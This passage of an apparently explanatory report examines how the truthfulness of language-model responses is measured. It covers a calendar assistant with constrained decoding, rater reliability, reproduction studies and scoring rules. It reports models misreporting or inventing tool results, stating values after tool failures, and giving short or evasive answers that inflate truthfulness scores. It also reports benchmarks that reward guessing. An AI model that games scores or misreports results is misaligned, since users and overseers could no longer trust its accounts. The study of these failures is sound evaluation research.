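The 94% is much higher than the 58% in the calendar calculation, but the conditions were easier. Thomson and colleagues kept the planted errors simple and expected raters to find most of them. The errors were also common, with 355 in 556 sentences. Raters who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, while a rater who has just approved 20 correct calendar responses may stop checking carefully.

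In a calendar study, researchers could take responses that experts had confirmed, change one detail in some of them, such as the month or the starting time, and show raters a mix of altered and unchanged responses. They could then measure how often raters miss the planted errors (the miss rate) and how often they flag unchanged responses as wrong (the false-alarm rate). At the study's pay of $0.15 per judgement, having three raters check 100 planted errors would cost $45 before fees. If they caught 58, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, giving a range of about 48% to 68%, much narrower than 42% to 84%.

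The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, such as the plausible but invented event title "Erin Go Bragh". Researchers could instead use real errors of this kind collected in a pilot study.

### Marking each error

A rater who answers "yes" to the question about incorrect information doesn't have to say what is incorrect. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, ask for more. Their raters underline each error, choose its type and give a correction where they can. There are six types:

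- a wrong number
- a wrong name, which covers people, places, organisations and days of the week
- another wrong word
- a context error, where the words are literally true but lead the reader to a false conclusion
- a statement that nobody can check in a reasonable time
- any other mistake

A rater using this method on "No, I didn't find any event on May 3rd" would underline "May" and write "March". The rater could hardly supply that correction without working out which date the user meant. If the calendar was also empty on May 3rd, the rater could mark a context error instead. Thomson and Reiter's example of a context error is a report that says Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points" right after describing the Grizzlies' scoring, although he scored those points for the other team. When Thomson and colleagues later tried the scheme on texts about politics, they added a separate error type for dates,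 which would also make sense for a calendar.

Thomson and Reiter recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the calendar study did, but were much more selective. After trouble with workers who put in little or no effort, they limited the task to workers with the site's "Masters" status and a US bachelor's degree, and paid about $20 an hour. Candidates also had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 who attempted the test, ten made no effort and four tried but failed. Four passed, but one of them declined further work, leaving three raters.

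These three raters checked 21 computer-written reports, averaging 289 words, and found 418 errors. Their kappa for agreement on the type of error was 0.79. This figure isn't directly comparable with the calendar ranges, because the task was different and the researchers had first corrected answers that broke the instructions.

In the most common disagreement, two raters marked an error and the third marked nothing. This happened with 117 of the 418 errors, by a count from the published table. When Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases, they found that the third rater had usually overlooked a real error. Even selected, well-paid raters miss many errors when they work alone.

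Raters using this method can count the same mistake differently. Suppose a report lists Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but those are Solomon Hill's figures. One rater might mark both numbers as wrong, while another marks only the name. Thomson and Reiter tell raters to choose the version with fewer errors, but in badly garbled passages it isn't obvious which that is. This affects how many errors raters count, but not whether they decide that a response contains any.

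This kind of marking is also expensive. Each report cost about $30 in payments and fees, and a researcher spent half an hour combining the three sets of marks. Calendar responses are a sentence or two long, so marking them would cost far less, but still more than asking for a yes-or-no rating.

### Expert checks

Once raters have marked specific errors, other people can check the marks. Thomson and colleagues did this with errors from 90 computer-written reports. They took 796 errors from the final list that the three raters hadn't all marked in exactly the same way. Four people reviewed each one: the three original raters, who weren't told their earlier answers, and one newcomer. All four accepted 88% of the errors, and at least three accepted 95%.

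The researchers could then score the original raters against the confirmed list. Each rater had found 82% to 87% of the errors, and any two together had found more than 95%. Of the errors each rater reported, 92% to 98% were valid. Both detection rates are probably too high, because the list came from the same raters' reports and leaves out any error that all three overlooked.

These results suggest having an expert examine every response to which at least one of the three raters objected, instead of relying on a majority vote. A majority vote discards a single rater's objection, although that rater may be the only one who noticed the error. For the constrained system, the expert would have examined between 71 and 96 of the 297 responses, a range calculated from the published agreement and score. The expert should also check a random sample of the responses that everyone passed, since errors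 that all three raters missed can only be found there.

Researchers can also give more weight to more reliable raters. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found this proposed as a remedy for unreliable labels, along with auditing labels and filtering out unreliable raters. Researchers could set the weights using planted errors, which show how reliable each rater is.

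### Do repeated evaluations agree?

A different group of raters might score the same responses quite differently. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, tests this by repeating published human evaluations of language systems as closely as possible.

One of its repeats, *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025), is about factual errors. In the original 2022 study, August and colleagues asked two raters whether each of 300 computer-written definitions of scientific terms, 100 from each of three systems, contained factually incorrect information. The repeat put the same question about the same definitions to two doctoral students in psychology. The table shows the percentage of definitions in which both raters found an error.

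| System | Original evaluation | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16 | 57 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 |

In the original evaluation, raters found errors in four times as many definitions from DExperts as from the SVM reranker. In the repeat, the three systems were within 6 points of each other, and the SVM reranker had the most errors. The definitions hadn't changed, so the differences between the two evaluations come from the raters and how they worked.

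Agreement between the two raters also fell, from 0.59 to 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. The new raters could search the internet when unsure but only sometimes did. They spent about three hours on the task, or 36 seconds per definition, half the time the researchers had estimated. They had trouble with incomplete or slightly inaccurate definitions and wanted clearer examples of what to count as an error.

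Florescu and colleagues then had people with relevant training rate the definitions in their own fields. Alpha rose to 0.68 for two medical students on 174 medical terms and to 0.79 for two physicists on 42 physics terms. However, the physics figure is sensitive to a single rating. The published percentages imply that the physicists both found errors in 39 definitions, disagreed about one and both accepted two. If one physicist had found an error in either of the two accepted definitions, alpha would have dropped to 0.48.

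Calendar raters have an easier task than these raters because they check whether a date matches the database and don't have to decide where to look or whom to believe. But the tied votes and arguably bad data in the calendar study show that some responses still require interpretation.

Repeating an evaluation can give the same overall ranking even when raters often disagree. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated an evaluation of explanations for fact-checkers' verdicts. Three people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.26 in the original study and 0.35 in the repeat, yet both groups ranked the explanations in the same order on average, with the human-written one first. One of the three new raters preferred a computer-written version. Individual differences can average out over many items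 if raters don't all lean the same way. Because the raters judged coverage rather than truth, this result doesn't show that truthfulness scores would be as stable.

Other repeats have failed. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser couldn't reproduce an evaluation of how fluently a model continued a text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers, so it's hard to tell why the results differed.

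Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for studies to repeat and found that only 13% of papers had sufficiently low barriers to reproduction (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*). More recent papers still leave out basic details. Mei and colleagues reviewed work from 2024 and 2025 and found that only around half of the papers included the guidelines that raters had followed, even though they counted any paper that gave some information about the guidelines.

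The calendar study would be easier to repeat than most because Fang and colleagues released their data, rules and trained models. The paper also includes the wording of the three questions and a picture of the rating form. Another team could show the same responses to new raters and add planted errors. This would test both the scores and the estimate that raters caught only 58% of the untruths.

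## Is it fair to compare constrained and unconstrained systems on these scores?

Constrained decoding raised the truthfulness score from 82.2% to 91.6% in the calendar study, and the grammar was almost the only difference between the two systems. The study is therefore good evidence of what a grammar adds to a particular language model. It is weaker evidence of which assistant would give users more correct information, because Fang and colleagues tested both systems only on requests that their rules could handle.

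### What the two systems shared

Both decoders used the same CodeT5-base model, which Fang and colleagues trained for ten passes through 8,938 calendar examples. For each request, both received the same prompt (the program followed by its result) and ran beam search with five candidates. Raters judged both systems on the same 297 requests. The gap in their scores therefore can't come from a larger model, better training data or easier requests.

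The MultiWOZ comparison lacks this control. The constrained system used CodeT5-base, while its competitor, MTTOD, was built separately. Most of MTTOD's failures came from filling in placeholders, so an unconstrained version of CodeT5-base might have done better than MTTOD.

Even in the calendar study, the constrained system as a whole had access to more information than its language model did. Its rules contain code that can run further computations on the calendar, such as counting the events on a date or picking out the first one, whereas the unconstrained model had to work out such facts from the program and the result. The rules also took hours of expert work, and Fang and colleagues don't describe any similar effort on the unconstrained system, such as adding software to compare every date in a response with the program's result.

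### Requests without rules

The test set contains only requests for which the rules could produce the gold response, because Fang and colleagues left out the rest. Real users also ask questions that nobody has written a rule for. Fang and colleagues don't report what share of calendar queries the rules cover, so the following example uses an invented figure.

Suppose the rules cover 70% of requests and the assistant uses unconstrained decoding for the rest. If both methods keep their published scores, the combined system's truthfulness score is

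0.7 × 91.6 + 0.3 × 82.2 = 88.8%

Its lead over purely unconstrained decoding is then 6.6 points instead of 9.4.

The assumption of equal scores is generous, because requests without rules are probably more unusual and harder to answer. If unconstrained decoding were truthful on only 70% of those requests, the combined system would score 85.1% and the purely unconstrained system 78.5%. The combined system would still lead by 6.6 points, because both systems give the same response when no rule applies. The lead would change only if the share of requests with rules changed.

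The rule writers could also look at the validation examples from which the test requests were drawn. Developers normally keep such examples out of a model's training data so that the scores measure how it handles new requests. Fang and colleagues did this for the language model but not for the rules. Rule writers who see a template produce a false sentence on a validation example can correct it, but mistakes that would appear only on new requests stay in the rules.

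New data can easily expose such mistakes. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), language models wrote rule-based programs that turn database facts into sentences. The programs ran without errors on the standard test set, but some failed on other test sets because the dates were in a different format.

### Gold responses from an earlier rule-based system

The gold responses in the calendar data came from an earlier assistant that also used rules and constraints. Such responses tend to have regular wording, so templates can reproduce them more easily than the varied sentences people write.

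The constrained system's advantage matters most for the automatic measures. The grammar always contained the gold response, so the system could in principle match it exactly every time. The unconstrained model had learned the same style from thousands of examples, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Truthfulness ratings depend less on the gold wording, because raters checked responses against the calendar. But the gold responses came from an earlier rule-based system whose output experts had approved, so "very close to gold" means only that the constrained system did about as well as that one. A skilled human assistant might write more helpful responses than either system.

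### Correct programs for every request

Both systems received the correct program for every request. An assistant in use has to write the program itself and sometimes gets it wrong.

Suppose a user asks about Thursday but the program searches Friday. The constrained system could respond "I didn't find any event on Friday", which may be true according to the calendar but doesn't answer the question. Wrong programs might therefore lower relevance scores more than truthfulness scores. The user can at least notice the mistake, because the response names the day.

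In the main comparison, the language model's input did not include what the user had said. An unconstrained model given the request might use the word "Thursday" to flag the mismatch, whereas a constrained model could do so only if someone had written a rule for it.

However, current models may not often catch such mistakes. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions about music using an analysis tool's report whose conclusion had been deliberately reversed. Every model followed the false conclusion, even when it also had the recording, and accuracy fell to 0%.

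### True by construction

If every rule is faithful, the constrained system can't contradict the program's result. In that case, it scores 91.6% rather than 100% mostly because of faulty data and rater mistakes.

The comparison isn't circular, because the unconstrained model could have reported every result correctly. If it had, the two scores would have been about equal, and the rules would have added nothing to truthfulness. The gap between the scores shows how often this model made errors that the rules prevented.

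Someone still has to check that the rules are faithful. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a study in which people examined a rule-based system's descriptions of 75 sets of facts and found several hallucinations. It also measured how much work it took to fix them.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what the grammar controls. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier constrained system, built at Facebook, that described weather forecasts and restaurants from a tree of facts. The tree could also specify how the facts related to each other, such as a contrast between no snow and heavy rain.

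The model wrote each response with bracketed labels that marked which fact each phrase expressed. The decoder rejected any label that didn't fit the tree and didn't let the model close a section until it covered all its facts. But the decoder constrained only the labels, so the model could still invent a fact by writing it without one, and it occasionally did. The calendar grammars prevent this by restricting the words themselves.

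Human raters judged 91.8% of the constrained weather responses correct, compared with 87.6% for the same model without the constraint. But the constrained decoder produced no valid response for about 1.5% of the weather examples. In most of these cases, it got stuck repeating a word, as in "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues removed all of these examples from every system's score.

Users would have received those failures. Counting them as incorrect lowers the constrained score to 90.4%. The unconstrained score would be between 86.3% and 87.8%, depending on how many of the removed examples that model got right. The gain would then be between 2.6 and 4.1 points, instead of 4.2. (This is a calculation from the published scores, using the approximate figure of 1.5%.)

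The scoring could help the constrained system in another way. Raters often overlooked a missing contrast or justification, so the researchers used software to mark such responses as incorrect, which affected 2.8% of all responses. These omissions were real errors, but the constrained decoder was designed to prevent them. Software that checked for invented facts might have marked more of the constrained system's responses as incorrect.

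### Changing the training data and the prompt

Fang and colleagues repeated the calendar comparison with less training data and with different prompts. The table gives BLEU scores and the share of responses that exactly matched the gold response.

| Training and prompt | BLEU, unconstrained | BLEU, constrained | Exact match, unconstrained | Exact match, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on calendar data | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
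| 3% of the training data | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| All training data (main comparison) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| All training data, program's result removed from the prompt | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| All training data, user's request added to the prompt | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The constrained system did better in every row, and the grammar helped more when the model had less training or less information. The grammar raised exact matches by 13 percentage points with 3% of the data and by 9 points with all the data.

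Fang and colleagues conclude from the result with 3% of the data that a few hours of rule writing are worth almost as much as a large amount of training data. This slightly overstates the result, because the constrained system with 3% of the data did worse than the fully trained unconstrained system on all five automatic measures, including exact match (0.39 against 0.47).

Removing the program's result isn't an even test of two ways of writing, because only the unconstrained system then has to guess the result.

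None of these experiments measured truthfulness, and a truthful system can score poorly on BLEU. In the first row, the constrained system had no training on calendar data and scored only 0.04, far below the 0.35 for random sampling from the same kind of grammar. Yet if the rules are faithful, all its responses were true. The untrained model probably ranked the permitted sentences poorly. BLEU can reveal that problem, but it doesn't measure how often either system misinformed users in any of the five settings.

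Fang and colleagues also suggest that more training data wouldn't easily fix the unconstrained system's errors, because it still scored poorly on truthfulness after training on all the examples. They had truthfulness ratings for only one amount of data, so they couldn't tell whether the error rate was still falling.

### How often do current models misreport results?

The 82.2% figure is for a small model from 2021. In the experiment by Lango and Dušek, six language experts answered yes-or-no questions about descriptions of 100 sets of database facts. BART, an older model trained for the task, stated unsupported facts in 40% of its descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that received only instructions, did so in 5%. The experts found no unsupported facts in the rule-based program's output.

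The larger model removed most of the advantage of using rules. With five failures against none, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06 (calculated from the published percentages), so the remaining difference isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. The experts also recorded smaller errors, such as misspelled names, in 7% of Llama's descriptions and none of the program's.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required them to call a tool and use what it returned. The table covers six of them. The last column leaves out tasks in which the model never called the tool, because the calendar model always had the result in its prompt. (The last column is a calculation from the published rates.)

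| Model | Didn't call the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Ignored or invented, after calling the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 40.4% |

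For the 17 models outside the Llama 3.1 family, the last figure is between 1% and 9%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the calendar scores, because Soni designed each task so that the tool's answer contradicted something the model might have learned, such as a well-known company's share price. A model won't have learned about a stranger's dentist appointment, so it should be less likely to ignore a calendar. By a simple automatic check, the median model ignored the tool's answer in 12.2% of finance tasks but only 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks. Two language models and an automatic rule assigned the labels in the table, and stronger models have come out since.

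Other tests give error rates as low as zero. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), Qwen 3 32B's responses reflected the tools' output in every case the researchers graded, though the test had only 75 queries.

Models make more errors when they have to work something out from the result. In the music experiment, they were almost perfect when the report included the answer. When it gave only measurements, needing a single reasoning step lowered scores by up to 43 percentage points. Newer models do better. With two steps on the hardest task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86%. In a calendar assistant, a question like "How many meetings do I have before lunch?" may require such a step. The calendar rules can count in code, so they may still help where a model would have to calculate.

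The calendar study also leaves out requests for which the database returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only unusable tool results. In 14.1% of cases, the model stated a value that the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for not answering. It never did so when the tool reported an error, but it did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and replaced the value with the word "redacted".

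Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state before answering whether the retrieval had worked. The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. A comparison with an unconstrained system can therefore depend heavily on how much effort its developers put into the prompt.

### What does a grammar do to the model's choices?

When a decoder removes forbidden tokens, it raises the probabilities of the remaining ones so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the permitted words "March" and "Sunday" had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4. If the decoder draws tokens at random from the new probabilities, it picks "March" with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

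Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this fact to prove that a constraint can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits it and the prompt stays the same. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model gives the correct answer. At each step t in that answer, let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens. The probability with the constraint is

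P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. It is greater than P if the grammar removes, at any step, a token to which the model gave nonzero probability.

The selected calendar requests met the most important condition here because the grammar always permitted the gold response. On other requests, a grammar might exclude the best response, and the proof would not apply. The proof is also about responses drawn at random, whereas the calendar study used beam search.

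Nguyen and colleagues tested constraints that use knowledge about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the grammar permitted only four-letter answers. Across their experiments, such constraints improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The calendar grammars use much more knowledge about the answer, because their rules already contain the correct date or name.

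A grammar that controls only format has much less effect on truth. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into JSON. All produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test of three models, enforcing the format changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The gain in the calendar study is evidence for grammars built from the data, but not much evidence for the format constraints that most developers use.

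### Distorted probabilities

Removing tokens one step at a time can also change the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model generates three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar permits only strings with exactly one 1: 001, 010 and 100. The model gives these three strings equal probability, so each should have a probability of ⅓ once the other strings are excluded.

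At the first step, both digits are permitted, and each has a probability of ½. If the model writes 1, only 00 can follow, so 100 has a probability of ½. The other two strings get ¼ each. The decoder makes 100 twice as likely as either of the others because the probability of each first digit doesn't depend on how many permitted strings start with it.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the grammar permits 17 equally likely strings, only one of which starts with 0. That string gets a probability of ½ instead of 1/17.

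Özgü and colleagues reduce this effect with a small additional model that estimates how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. On grammars for database queries and logical expressions, the corrected probabilities were on average four to five times closer to the intended ones, by a standard distance measure. Decoding took at most 25% longer.

For a calendar assistant with faithful rules, this distortion can favour an awkward or uninformative response, but not a false one. Beam search compares several partial texts, so the fractions above don't apply to it directly, but it can also drop a good response early if the opening words have low probability.

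### Can constraints make answers worse?

The distortion matters more when the model has to find the answer while it writes. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the example "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" The correct answer is 14, but a model that had to reply immediately in JSON gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. Without that constraint, the model would probably have started with ordinary words. The grammar instead forced it to produce a series of tokens to which it assigned low probability before it gave the number.

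Reddy and colleagues let each model write a draft without constraints first and applied the grammar only to the final answer. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that losses like these come mainly from differences in the prompt and the output format. A model that has to reason inside a JSON field is doing a different task from one that can reason freely. When they kept the prompt and format the same, the constrained version did as well as the unconstrained one or better.

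*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds otherwise for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than 6 percentage points in either direction. Enforcing the grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The gpt-oss-20b figure is noisy, but the effect varies enough between models that developers should test the one they plan to use.

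Constraining the calendar model with a grammar could do less harm, because the program had already found the answer and the model only had to put it into words. Its grammaticality score was as high with the grammar as without it.

### A fairer comparison

To find out which system would serve users better, researchers should freeze the rules before they draw the test requests. Sethi and colleagues did something similar with their prompts: they divided 16 subject areas into two halves in advance, compared candidate prompts on one half, and ran the chosen prompt once on the other. In a calendar study, rule writers could work from the training examples without ever seeing the test requests.

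The test should include requests that no rule covers, in the same proportion as users make them. Researchers would need to decide beforehand what the constrained system does with these requests, and count it as a failure if the system gets stuck. Separate scores for covered and uncovered requests would show whether a poor result came from bad rules or too few rules.

Both systems should also run from the user's request to the final response, using the same component to write the programs. Some programs would then be wrong, and some searches would return nothing usable. The unconstrained model should receive the request as well as the program's result, since a developer would have no reason to withhold the request. Raters would have to check responses against the request and the full calendar, because checking them against the program's result would miss these errors.

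Which unconstrained system to use depends on the question. Using the same model for both systems, as in the original study, isolates the effect of the grammar. A developer choosing a product also needs a comparison with a strong current model whose prompt has had about as much work as the constrained system's rules.

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a response. Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle hid this information in their evaluation of shopping assistants. Fang and colleagues, two of whom rated the MultiWOZ responses, don't mention doing so. Showing responses in random order, without system names, would make it harder for raters to favour one system.

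Such a test might need more requests than the original. If the rules covered 70% of requests and the older model's error rates stayed the same, detecting the expected gain of 6.6 points could take up to about 325 requests, for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. Now suppose that a current model made errors in 3% of its responses and the rules prevented all of them on the requests they covered. The gain would be only 2.1 points. Detecting it would take about 370 requests with perfect raters, or about 1,800 if rater mistakes raised the share of discordant pairs to 10%. (These figures use the sample-size formula for paired ratings. The 70% and 3% are assumptions.)

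## Can a system score well on truthfulness by saying less?

The calendar study's truthfulness question covers only incorrect information, so a response fails for a wrong date but not for a missing one. An assistant that checked the calendar every time and responded only "I've checked your calendar" would score 100% without giving users the information they asked for.

Longer responses also tend to contain more details that could be wrong. If an assistant gets each detail right 97% of the time, independently of the others, a response that only says an event exists is true 97% of the time. If the response adds the title, date, start time and end time, all five details are right only 86% of the time, so the assistant could score 11 points higher by leaving those four out. In the calendar study, random sampling matched the gold responses on truthfulness partly because some of its responses were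 so generic.

### "Looks like it"

One user asked, "Can you find me any events during last March?" The gold response gave the event's title, date and time. The unconstrained system got the title and time wrong, and the constrained system responded, "Looks like it."

That response is true and could pass all three of the study's questions. It has no grammar errors or incorrect information, and on a literal reading it doesn't misunderstand the request, because the user asked whether the assistant could find any events. But the user has to ask again to learn what the event was.

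The search for the most probable response may explain why the system's responses were so short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Looks like it" a total probability of 0.02 and the opening "Yes, I found one event last March. It was" a probability of 0.4. After that opening, it gives the wrong title a probability of 0.6 and the right title only 0.01. The full true response then has a probability of at most 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The grammar rules out the wrong title, and "Looks like it" is more probable than the full true response. The study didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, short responses should occur mainly where the model would have made a mistake without the grammar.

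### Omissions and additions in 100 responses

Fang and colleagues found roughly this when they compared 100 responses from each system with the gold responses. They counted 19 untruths from the unconstrained system and none from the constrained one. They also counted omissions, which are pieces of information in the gold response that the system's response leaves out, and additions, which are pieces of correct information that the gold response lacks.

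| Difference from the gold response | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 3 | 11 |
| Addition | 17 | 18 |
| Other wording, same information | 10 | 13 |

Of the constrained system's 11 omissions, 3 were identical to what the unconstrained system wrote, 7 came on requests where the unconstrained system had written something false, and 1 fit neither description.

So the constrained system avoided 7 of the 19 untruths by giving a shorter response, and the other 12 without leaving anything out. Saying less accounts for about 37% of the improvement, although with only 19 cases the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 59%. Even if omissions count as failures just like untruths, the constrained system is ahead, with 11 failures against 22. Twelve requests failed only under the unconstrained system and one only under the constrained system, which gives p = 0.003 on McNemar's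 exact test. (These are calculations from the published counts, which put each response in one category.)

In the system's defence, Fang and colleagues see no systematic bias towards short answers, because both systems produced more additions than omissions. They also note that the gold responses are inconsistent in how much detail they give, and that some gold responses to similar requests are just as short as "Looks like it".

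The first point is true of the comparison with the gold responses. But compared with the unconstrained system, constrained decoding left additions almost unchanged and raised omissions from 3 to 11. An extra detail for one user also doesn't make up for a missing title for another. Because of the second point, the count of 11 could be too high or too low. Some of those responses wouldn't count as omissions if the gold response had happened to be short, and other short responses aren't counted because they match a short gold response.

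As remedies, the researchers suggest making the decoder penalise short responses or weighting the grammar's rules so that the grammar can favour more descriptive responses. They also warn that unhelpful omissions could make the system risky to use in some settings.

### How a true response can mislead

Leaving something out does more harm when it leads the user to assume something false. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation normally expect each other to cooperate. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Because listeners rely on this, a user who asks what is on their calendar today and is told "You have a meeting at 10" will assume it is the only one. The response is still literally true if there is another meeting at 11.

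The mistaken booking with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith is a more serious case. If the assistant says only "Done, I've booked your meeting", the user has no reason to check, so Sarah never gets an invitation and Tara gets one she doesn't expect.

Fang and colleagues point out that when two people talk, repeating all the details of a request would often break the maxim of quantity by saying too much. With an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, repeating the details is useful because it lets users catch errors and can increase their trust when there are none.

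The calendar ratings don't measure whether a system can score well by saying less, because the requests were all questions about events and each came with a correct program. In a study that included bookings, "Done, I've booked your meeting" could pass a check against the database despite leaving out details, since the new meeting is there. Raters could mark the omission as a context error, one of Thomson and Reiter's categories, if the instructions told them to consider what a response leaves out.

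### True answers and useful answers

A system can score higher on truthfulness while giving fewer useful answers, as an invented example shows. System A gives a definite answer to all of 100 questions and gets 82 right. System B gives a definite answer to 60 of them, gets 58 right, and says something vague but true about the other 40. B scores 98% on truthfulness, compared with 82% for A. B gives 16 fewer false answers than A, but also 24 fewer useful true ones.

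*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore also measures whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, which is false.

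The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers 58% of the time but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often the largest GPT-3 was truthful, but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. A developer who looked only at truthfulness could have mistaken more evasive answers for an improvement.

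### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Another approach is to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as a grader does for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The paper reports the share of all questions that a model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. It also combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low.

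Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual knowledge, instead subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones to get a net score. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is incorrect answers divided by all answers that weren't correct, including refusals and partial answers. The table applies these measures to the two invented systems, counting B's vague answers as not attempted.

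| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with vague answers counted as true | 82% | 98% |
| Correct, of all questions | 82% | 58% |
| Correct, of attempted questions | 82% | 97% |
| F-score | 82 | 72.5 |
| Net score | 64 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 100% | 5% |

A and B each do better on three of the measures. A does very badly on hallucination rate because it never declines to answer, so all its failures are incorrect answers. Any system that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

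The F-score still rewards some guessing. If a system's F-score is F, answering one more question improves it whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. System B should therefore guess on any question where it has a better than 36% chance. (This follows from the formula for the harmonic mean.)

### How much credit should "I don't know" get?

Benchmarks for language models usually have the opposite fault to the calendar study's truthfulness question, because they favour guessing over admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions suggest that such an answer may score below a fair one with factual errors. Where "I don't know" earns nothing, a model asked for a stranger's birthday scores better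 on average by guessing, even though its chance of being right is small. The paper argues that optimising for such scores produces models that guess.

They propose telling the model in advance what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and an incorrect answer lose L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

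This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it should be more than 75% sure, and with 9 points, more than 90%.

An equivalent rule gives partial credit, t, for not answering and nothing for an incorrect answer. The model should then answer when p is greater than t. Ordinary accuracy sets t at 0, so the model should always guess. The calendar study's truthfulness question in effect sets t at 1. A vague response passes just as a correct one does, so a system gains nothing by risking a definite answer.

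With credit t for each vague answer, System B scores 58 + 40t and System A scores 82. They tie when t is 0.6, which is equivalent to giving vague answers no credit and deducting 1.5 points for each false one. Someone who would deduct more than 1.5 points should prefer B. A is the better choice for a trivia game, and B is probably better for a medication schedule.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the argument, tests how these rules affect developers' choices. The researchers had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and withhold the answer if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its net score rose from 43 to 52. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its net score rose from 2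 to 21. A developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. Without the check, at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored worse than a system that never answered.

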